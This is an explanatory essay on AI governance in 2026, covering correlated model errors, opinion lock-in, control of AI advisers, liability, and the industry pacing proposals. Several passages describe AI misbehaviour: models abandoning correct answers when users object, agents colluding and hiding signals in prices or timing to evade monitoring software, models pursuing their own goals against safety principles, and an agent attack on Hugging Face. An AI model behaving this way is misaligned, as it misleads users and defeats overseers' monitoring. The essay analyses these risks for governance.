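Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would match only a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which governments would most want to use. Getting advice from several companies' models was not enough to remove the overlap.

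Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimity on new or ambiguous questions as a warning sign, and combining models that have really different training with human review and checks that follow fixed rules. When one AI model grades another, it can miss mistakes that come from habits they share, and it may also favour reasoning in its own style. Any models added to a group have to be good as well as different. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question, while the ten best bots nearly matched them.

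Human review doesn't guarantee independence either. The superforecasters and experts of 2022 had different backgrounds, but both groups underestimated AI. If reviewers ask an AI for its opinion before they form their own, they may simply approve its mistakes.

### When answers shape the views they come from

AI models learn from what people write, and people increasingly write with the help of AI. The *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes research that Tianyi Qiu presented at the first post-AGI workshop on "culture lock-in", in which this loop can fix a belief, value or practice in place.

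Suppose 55 per cent of people believe a claim about AI. An adviser that everyone uses always gives the most common answer, and each year it persuades a tenth of those who still disagree. After ten years, about 84 per cent believe the claim, without any new evidence. A survey would seem to show strong public agreement, and the next model would learn from text most of which supported the claim. If the claim were false, the error would be harder to detect than before.

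People can also influence a model's answers during a conversation. Omni's *Studie* reports on research by UNESCO and University College London in which AI models gave simple climate facts correctly but repeatedly backed away from correct answers when the user objected. An AI adviser that does this will tell opposing camps what each already believes. So AI could make a society too uniform on questions where people trust it, and more divided on questions where they object to its answers.

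People may not correct these errors. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article in The Standard about the *International AI Safety Report*, cites a study in which people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if they trusted it more or if correcting them took extra effort. It also mentions early clinical evidence that professionals who rely heavily on AI can lose some of their skills. A society could then lose the people who can notice when its AI advisers are wrong.

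People can use this loop deliberately. At the same workshop, Jacob Steinhardt proposed filling the internet with high-quality examples of AI acting on good values, so that future models would learn from them. Someone with other aims could do the same with different examples.

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes several tools that address this failure. Tracing a claim to its origin would show when a thousand articles rest on one AI answer, and published tests could compare how readily different models flatter their users. A simpler safeguard is to record people's opinions before they consult an AI, as the Habermas Machine experiments did. Researchers could also follow groups who agree not to use an AI adviser on a subject, although such groups will be hard to find if nearly everyone uses AI for nearly everything. An adviser that reported how opinion was divided, instead of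 giving only the most common answer, would at least keep exposing people to minority views.

### Who controls the adviser?

A company or government that runs a popular AI adviser can influence the public without telling obvious lies. Suppose 10 million people are about to vote in a referendum, with 5.1 million against a proposal and 4.9 million for it. They all use the same adviser, which persuades one in 50 opponents to switch sides. The proposal then wins by 4,000 votes. Few people would notice anything odd about their own conversation, and an investigator would need a very large sample to find the effect.

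There is evidence that such influence is possible. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models about political issues. A model's persuasiveness depended more on its training and instructions than on its size or how well it tailored its arguments to the individual. An owner could therefore persuade people with a fairly ordinary model, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

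Groups outside the company that builds a model can also influence it. A government that controls what its press publishes also controls some of the text that models learn from, including models built in other countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a paper on this influence, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

A mediator gives its operator a less visible kind of power. If three compromise statements would each win a majority, the operator can put forward the one it prefers, even though every participant votes freely. The Habermas Machine's simulated election limits this power if participants or outside inspectors can check that the system ran the election as described and didn't drop a popular draft beforehand.

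Openness is one remedy. X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and look for manipulation. Language models are much harder to inspect, but evaluators could ask them the same questions while posing as thousands of different users, and publish any consistent bias in the answers. Evaluators who depended on the model's developer for access would face the same pressures as METR. A public body could do this work under rules like those that keep the UN panel independent of governments, companies and the UN itself.

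Competition among advisers would also help, because an owner who biased one adviser would reach fewer people. But the UN panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, so a country might have many brands of adviser and still depend on a few developers. Competition also lets people choose whichever adviser agrees with them. A public ranking could counter this by favouring advisers that people from opposing camps both find helpful, much as Community Notes does with notes. The ranking would also need regular accuracy tests, since people from opposing camps can all trust an adviser that is wrong.

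## Which institutions could make cooperation hold?

Ten factory owners who accept the same findings about their river still need a rule, a way to notice when someone breaks it, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking it. Most institutions meet only one of these needs, so a society has to combine several kinds, and a gap in one can make the others useless. For example, an inspector who discovers a breach can achieve little if nobody can tell whose AI system committed it.

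### Ostrom's principles among AI agents

Elinor Ostrom found that long-lasting fisheries, pastures and irrigation works tended to share eight features. Everyone knew who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and the users could help to change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated breaches, and people could settle disputes cheaply. The government let the users make their own rules. Large systems consisted of smaller ones, each with its own responsibilities. Dasdan (2025) notes in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that many shared resources lack such conditions. AI agents would put some of these resources under new strain.

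Copying agents makes it harder to say who the users of a shared resource are. Suppose ten owners each send one agent to a shared energy reserve, which gives every agent an equal share. If one owner sends 91 copies instead, it gets 91 of the 100 shares. Quotas and votes on rule changes therefore have to be assigned per owner, so someone must know which owner each agent serves.

Penalties that grow with each breach require a record of who committed the earlier ones. A villager who takes too much water is still the same villager next year, but an AI agent can come back under a new name, or its owner can delete it and start another, so the record has to follow the owner. Even then, offences are hard to count. Suppose a fault in one model makes 1,000 copies overdraw a shared resource on the same morning. Treating this as one first offence is too lenient if the owner knew about the fault, but treating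 it as 1,000 offences could bankrupt an owner who made an honest mistake.

Agents can act too fast for inspectors to stop them. An agent that can draw 1,000 litres a second will empty a reservoir of a million litres in about 17 minutes, so a daily inspection would come too late. A valve that limits each owner to 10,000 litres a day would prevent the loss, and inspectors could then check the valve instead of the agents. Similar limits should work for electricity, computing power and payments, which pass through equipment that somebody controls. They would work less well for clean air or public attention.

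AI could make other principles easier to follow. Systems could adjust quotas during a dry week, settle small disputes in seconds and ask every owner about a proposed change. Fast local systems could handle daily quotas while slower human bodies set the yearly totals. But people without an agent would need another way to be heard. Whether users may make their own rules also depends on governments, as AI companies found in 2026 when they discussed slowing down together.

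### Making owners answer for their agents

Registering every agent is probably unrealistic. A RAND publication describes millions of models, agents and applications spreading faster than any government can track, many built on models that anyone can download. A more modest scheme would require an identified owner only when an agent does something that matters to others, such as opening a bank account, signing a contract or drawing on the power grid. Banks and grid operators could refuse agents without one. Owners could still lend or steal identities, but a lender would risk being held liable for what the borrower did.

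Once an agent has a known owner, a court can make the owner pay for damage the agent causes. In the river example, each unit of use earns an owner 7 and costs the other nine owners 27 in total. If the user had to repay the 27 whenever a court traced the damage, using the river would become unprofitable once the court traced more than about 26 per cent of cases.

But an owner could run the agent through a shell company that owns almost nothing. If the company has assets of 5, it can lose at most 5, which is less than the 7 it gains. A regulator could demand a deposit before the agent starts work. If the court traces half of all cases, the deposit has to exceed 14.

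Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law. He also thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. Zvi quotes him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees. The shell company shows one reason liability is not enough. Another is that having to pay afterward does nothing to deter a harm so large that no company could pay for it.

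### Markets with the rules built in

Courts are slow, so some researchers want to build rules into the markets where agents trade. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and others at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers a future in which general intelligence emerges from many specialised agents that trade and delegate work. It proposes audits, reputation systems and oversight for these agents, and markets with limited connections to the rest of the economy so that a failure inside can't easily spread. Limiting those connections also makes a market less useful, so owners who wanted real work done would have a reason to use a less restricted one.

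*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and describes a "governance graph", a formal map of a group of agents that defines who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Software monitors the agents and applies rewards and penalties so that following the rules becomes each agent's best choice. The aim is to change the payoffs, much as a binding vote did for the hundred parties and their common fund.

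The proposal responds to three problems. Models may develop goals of their own, they may override safety principles to pursue those goals, and agents that each serve their owner faithfully may collude. The first two problems don't arise if every system is aligned, but the third still does. A companion paper applies the framework to this kind of collusion in a simulated market where sellers compete by choosing how much to produce.

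Such a system would have to make collusion unprofitable without driving honest sellers out of the market. The two sellers who kept their price at 9 each earned 250 a week by colluding and almost nothing by competing. If the monitoring software detects collusion in one week out of ten, the fine must exceed 2,500 to outweigh that gain. If the software also wrongly accuses honest sellers in one week out of 50, they would lose an average of 50 a week and leave the market, because competition already leaves them with hardly any profit. If someone reviewed the evidence before each fine and reduced false accusations to one week in 1,000, the average loss would fall to 2.50 a week.

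Agents might also avoid detection by hiding signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions, as Pierucci and colleagues point out. Someone must also have the power to impose the graph. A marketplace operator does, but sellers who prefer to collude may move to a marketplace without a graph, so the law might have to require something similar in every marketplace.

### Agreements between states

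No court can seize a deposit from a state that breaks a treaty, so each state needs its own evidence that the others are complying. A promise is easier to check if breaking it takes resources that are hard to hide completely, such as the enormous numbers of chips and large amounts of electricity needed to train a leading AI model. Checking a promise to test every model before use requires inspectors inside the companies, and checking a promise that no model will design its successor would require someone to watch how researchers use their models day to day.

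Limits on chips also weaken over time. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the number of chips needed to train a given model. After three years, a state limited to 100,000 chips could train a model that would have taken 800,000 when the treaty began.

Earlier treaties have had mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did much better. It restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members replace them. Every member of the UN eventually joined.

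Dasdan argues that AI lacks the conditions that helped limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. AI has no ready substitute, the field is easier to enter, and the same systems serve both armies and businesses. He calls verification impossible, and he cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The example shows that we should expect little restraint between countries at war, but it is weak evidence about rivals at peace. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its claim about verification is too strong for promises about large data centres.

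In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump and President Xi planned to develop the idea at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu said much would depend on whether the text defined an "incident" and on who answered at each end of the channel. These steps are much smaller than an arms control treaty for AI, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

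A hotline could help if American AI agents broke into a Chinese power station by accident, because Washington could explain before Beijing responded. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the explanation would be convincing only with evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. The two governments would have to agree beforehand to keep such records and show them to each other.

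Other countries have fewer places to negotiate. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all governments but makes no binding rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a separate UN process on verification before the next major leap in AI. It also recommends that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks help set the standards, and that a body with authority beyond any one coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would likely be based in Shanghai.

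Competition between such groups could weaken them. Suppose joining a treaty slows a country's development, a loss worth 3, but members share chips and models worth 5 that outsiders can't get. The country gains 2 by joining. If a rival group offers outsiders chips worth 4, the reward for joining falls to 1, which is less than the loss of 3, so the country stays out. To prevent this, the groups would have to agree not to reward each other's rule-breakers.

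A state may also be unwilling to offer the reward that would work best. Amodei, for instance, wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. The restrictions may preserve an American lead, but chips are probably among the things China would most want in return for accepting limits.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what its competitors did. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

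In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them eventually signed. They wrote that society might need to buy time as AI began to automate AI research, but that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing everyone together, but did not ask their employers to stop. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the letter helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The parties to an assurance problem lack that kind of common knowledge.

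On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of agents might do. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting progress. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
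- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which it could do regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call on the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and Altman pledged to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI.

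**Would each slow down if the others did?** Suppose four companies lead the field. If all four slow down, each gets 10. A company that slows down while any other races gets nothing, because it loses customers and the world is no safer. A company that races gets 6 whatever the others do. Slowing down is therefore the better choice only if there is more than a 60 per cent chance that all three rivals will do the same. If each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all three will is 51 per cent. Slowing down is then worth about 5.1, so the company races. If each has a 90 per cent chance, slowing down is worth about 7.3, so the company slows down. Evaluators who could confirm what each company was doing might raise each rival's chance of slowing down from 80 to 90 per cent.

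If a company got 12 by racing while the other three held back, but only 10 by holding back too, it would race even if it trusted them completely. To deter it, the expected penalty would have to be more than 2. If inspectors caught one breach in four, the penalty itself would therefore have to be more than 8.

The companies mostly describe the milder problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and later argued that a company that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same. But Amodei warns that a single company that broke the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation. That suggests he doesn't expect trust to be enough.

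A joint slowdown might be illegal in the United States. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts could treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown that could harm their paying customers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

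The phrase in that title comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said that genuine cooperation on safety is already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a useful precedent, a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. The officials' answer therefore helps companies warn one another about a dangerous flaw but does little to help them slow down together.

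A law would avoid the difficulty, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with one another. But on 29 September the White House settled for a voluntary accord with six technology companies. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Companies that break the accord face no legal penalty, so it could help them trust one another a little more but couldn't stop a company that preferred to race.

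On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. However, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is useful because readers can draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

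On 30 November the two companies made competing proposals within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced developers. It would let regulators block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and raise them as safety methods improve. Diario TI points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

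OpenAI would measure capability partly by "perplexity", which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that scores are hard to compare between companies and that the measure doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure, which any limit would need.

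Anthropic also acted alone when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. It said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It will try a 14-day waiting period, during which it may use a new model for safety research but not to make future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

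Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would add about 12 to 18 months in total, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger. By Amodei's own standard, the voluntary wait is far too short, and only his proposed law would come near it.

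The companies acted without waiting for one another, but mostly in ways that required only a tolerable sacrifice. Both kept releasing leading models in the autumn, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. They left the step that required the greatest sacrifice, a lasting limit on their pace, to a future law or agreement. They still had no common measure of progress, no inspector with full access to every company and no penalty for racing.

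If a slowdown also required Chinese companies, and they had only an even chance of joining, the value of slowing down in the four-company example would halve, from 7.3 to about 3.6, and every company would race. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone for a while. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

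*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument and suggests starting with American rules that could later become part of an international agreement. Fewer parties would then have to trust one another at first. But the benefit of copying is hard to estimate, and ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to reduce the US lead. A long slowdown would probably still require China's participation.

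### When the rules themselves fail

Ferguson suspects regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A rule can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. If complying costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion can easily afford it, but a rival with revenue of $20 million will have to close. Amodei would apply his rules only to the most advanced developers, which avoids much of this problem as long as smaller companies can grow without suddenly facing the full cost.

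Asking for an antitrust exemption raises more suspicion than asking for regulation, because an exemption would let companies decide among themselves what to restrict. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. If Congress granted one anyway, the exemption could cover only safety measures, require the companies to publish what they agreed, and expire after a year or two. To renew it, the companies would have to show that they had used it well.

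An expiry date would have the opposite effect on a safety rule that companies dislike. They could end the rule just by delaying its renewal, which is easy in a divided legislature. It would be better to schedule a review of such a rule but keep it in force until lawmakers agree to change it. In each case, the public should remain protected if lawmakers do nothing.

Reviews have to be frequent because AI changes faster than most laws, a problem Amodei describes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Suppose a law applies to models that can do tasks above a certain length, and the length of task the best models can do doubles every four months. By a review two years later, the best models can do tasks 64 times as long. The law may then cover many ordinary products without singling out the models that are now dangerous.

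Lawmakers could put the purpose of a rule in the statute and let an agency change the numbers. Amodei's waiting period would work this way, since the agency could lengthen it. OpenAI's limits could rise when safety improves, but they should also be able to fall when evaluators find a new danger. Superhuman systems could draft proposed changes within hours and test them in simulated markets. The agency would still need time to hear from the people affected, and it would become a more attractive target for capture as its powers grew.

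Companies can also follow the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose. Zvi doubts that any rule requiring risk reports could stop a determined company from complying with an empty report. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another for its real decisions. Independent audits would help if the auditors could examine the work behind a report and had somewhere to take their objections.

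Penalties matter as much as audits. A fine of $10 million won't deter a company that expects to earn $1 billion by releasing a model early, but an order blocking the release takes away the gain. A captured or vindictive regulator could abuse the power to block releases, so it's important that the regulator follow a clear procedure, as Amodei proposes, and that a court can overturn its orders quickly.

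Having several enforcers makes it harder for a company to escape oversight by capturing one. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. But if the enforcers all relied on the same company report, they could all make the same mistake, as ten copies of one AI adviser could. Each would need its own access to the evidence, and companies would have the burden of answering to each one.
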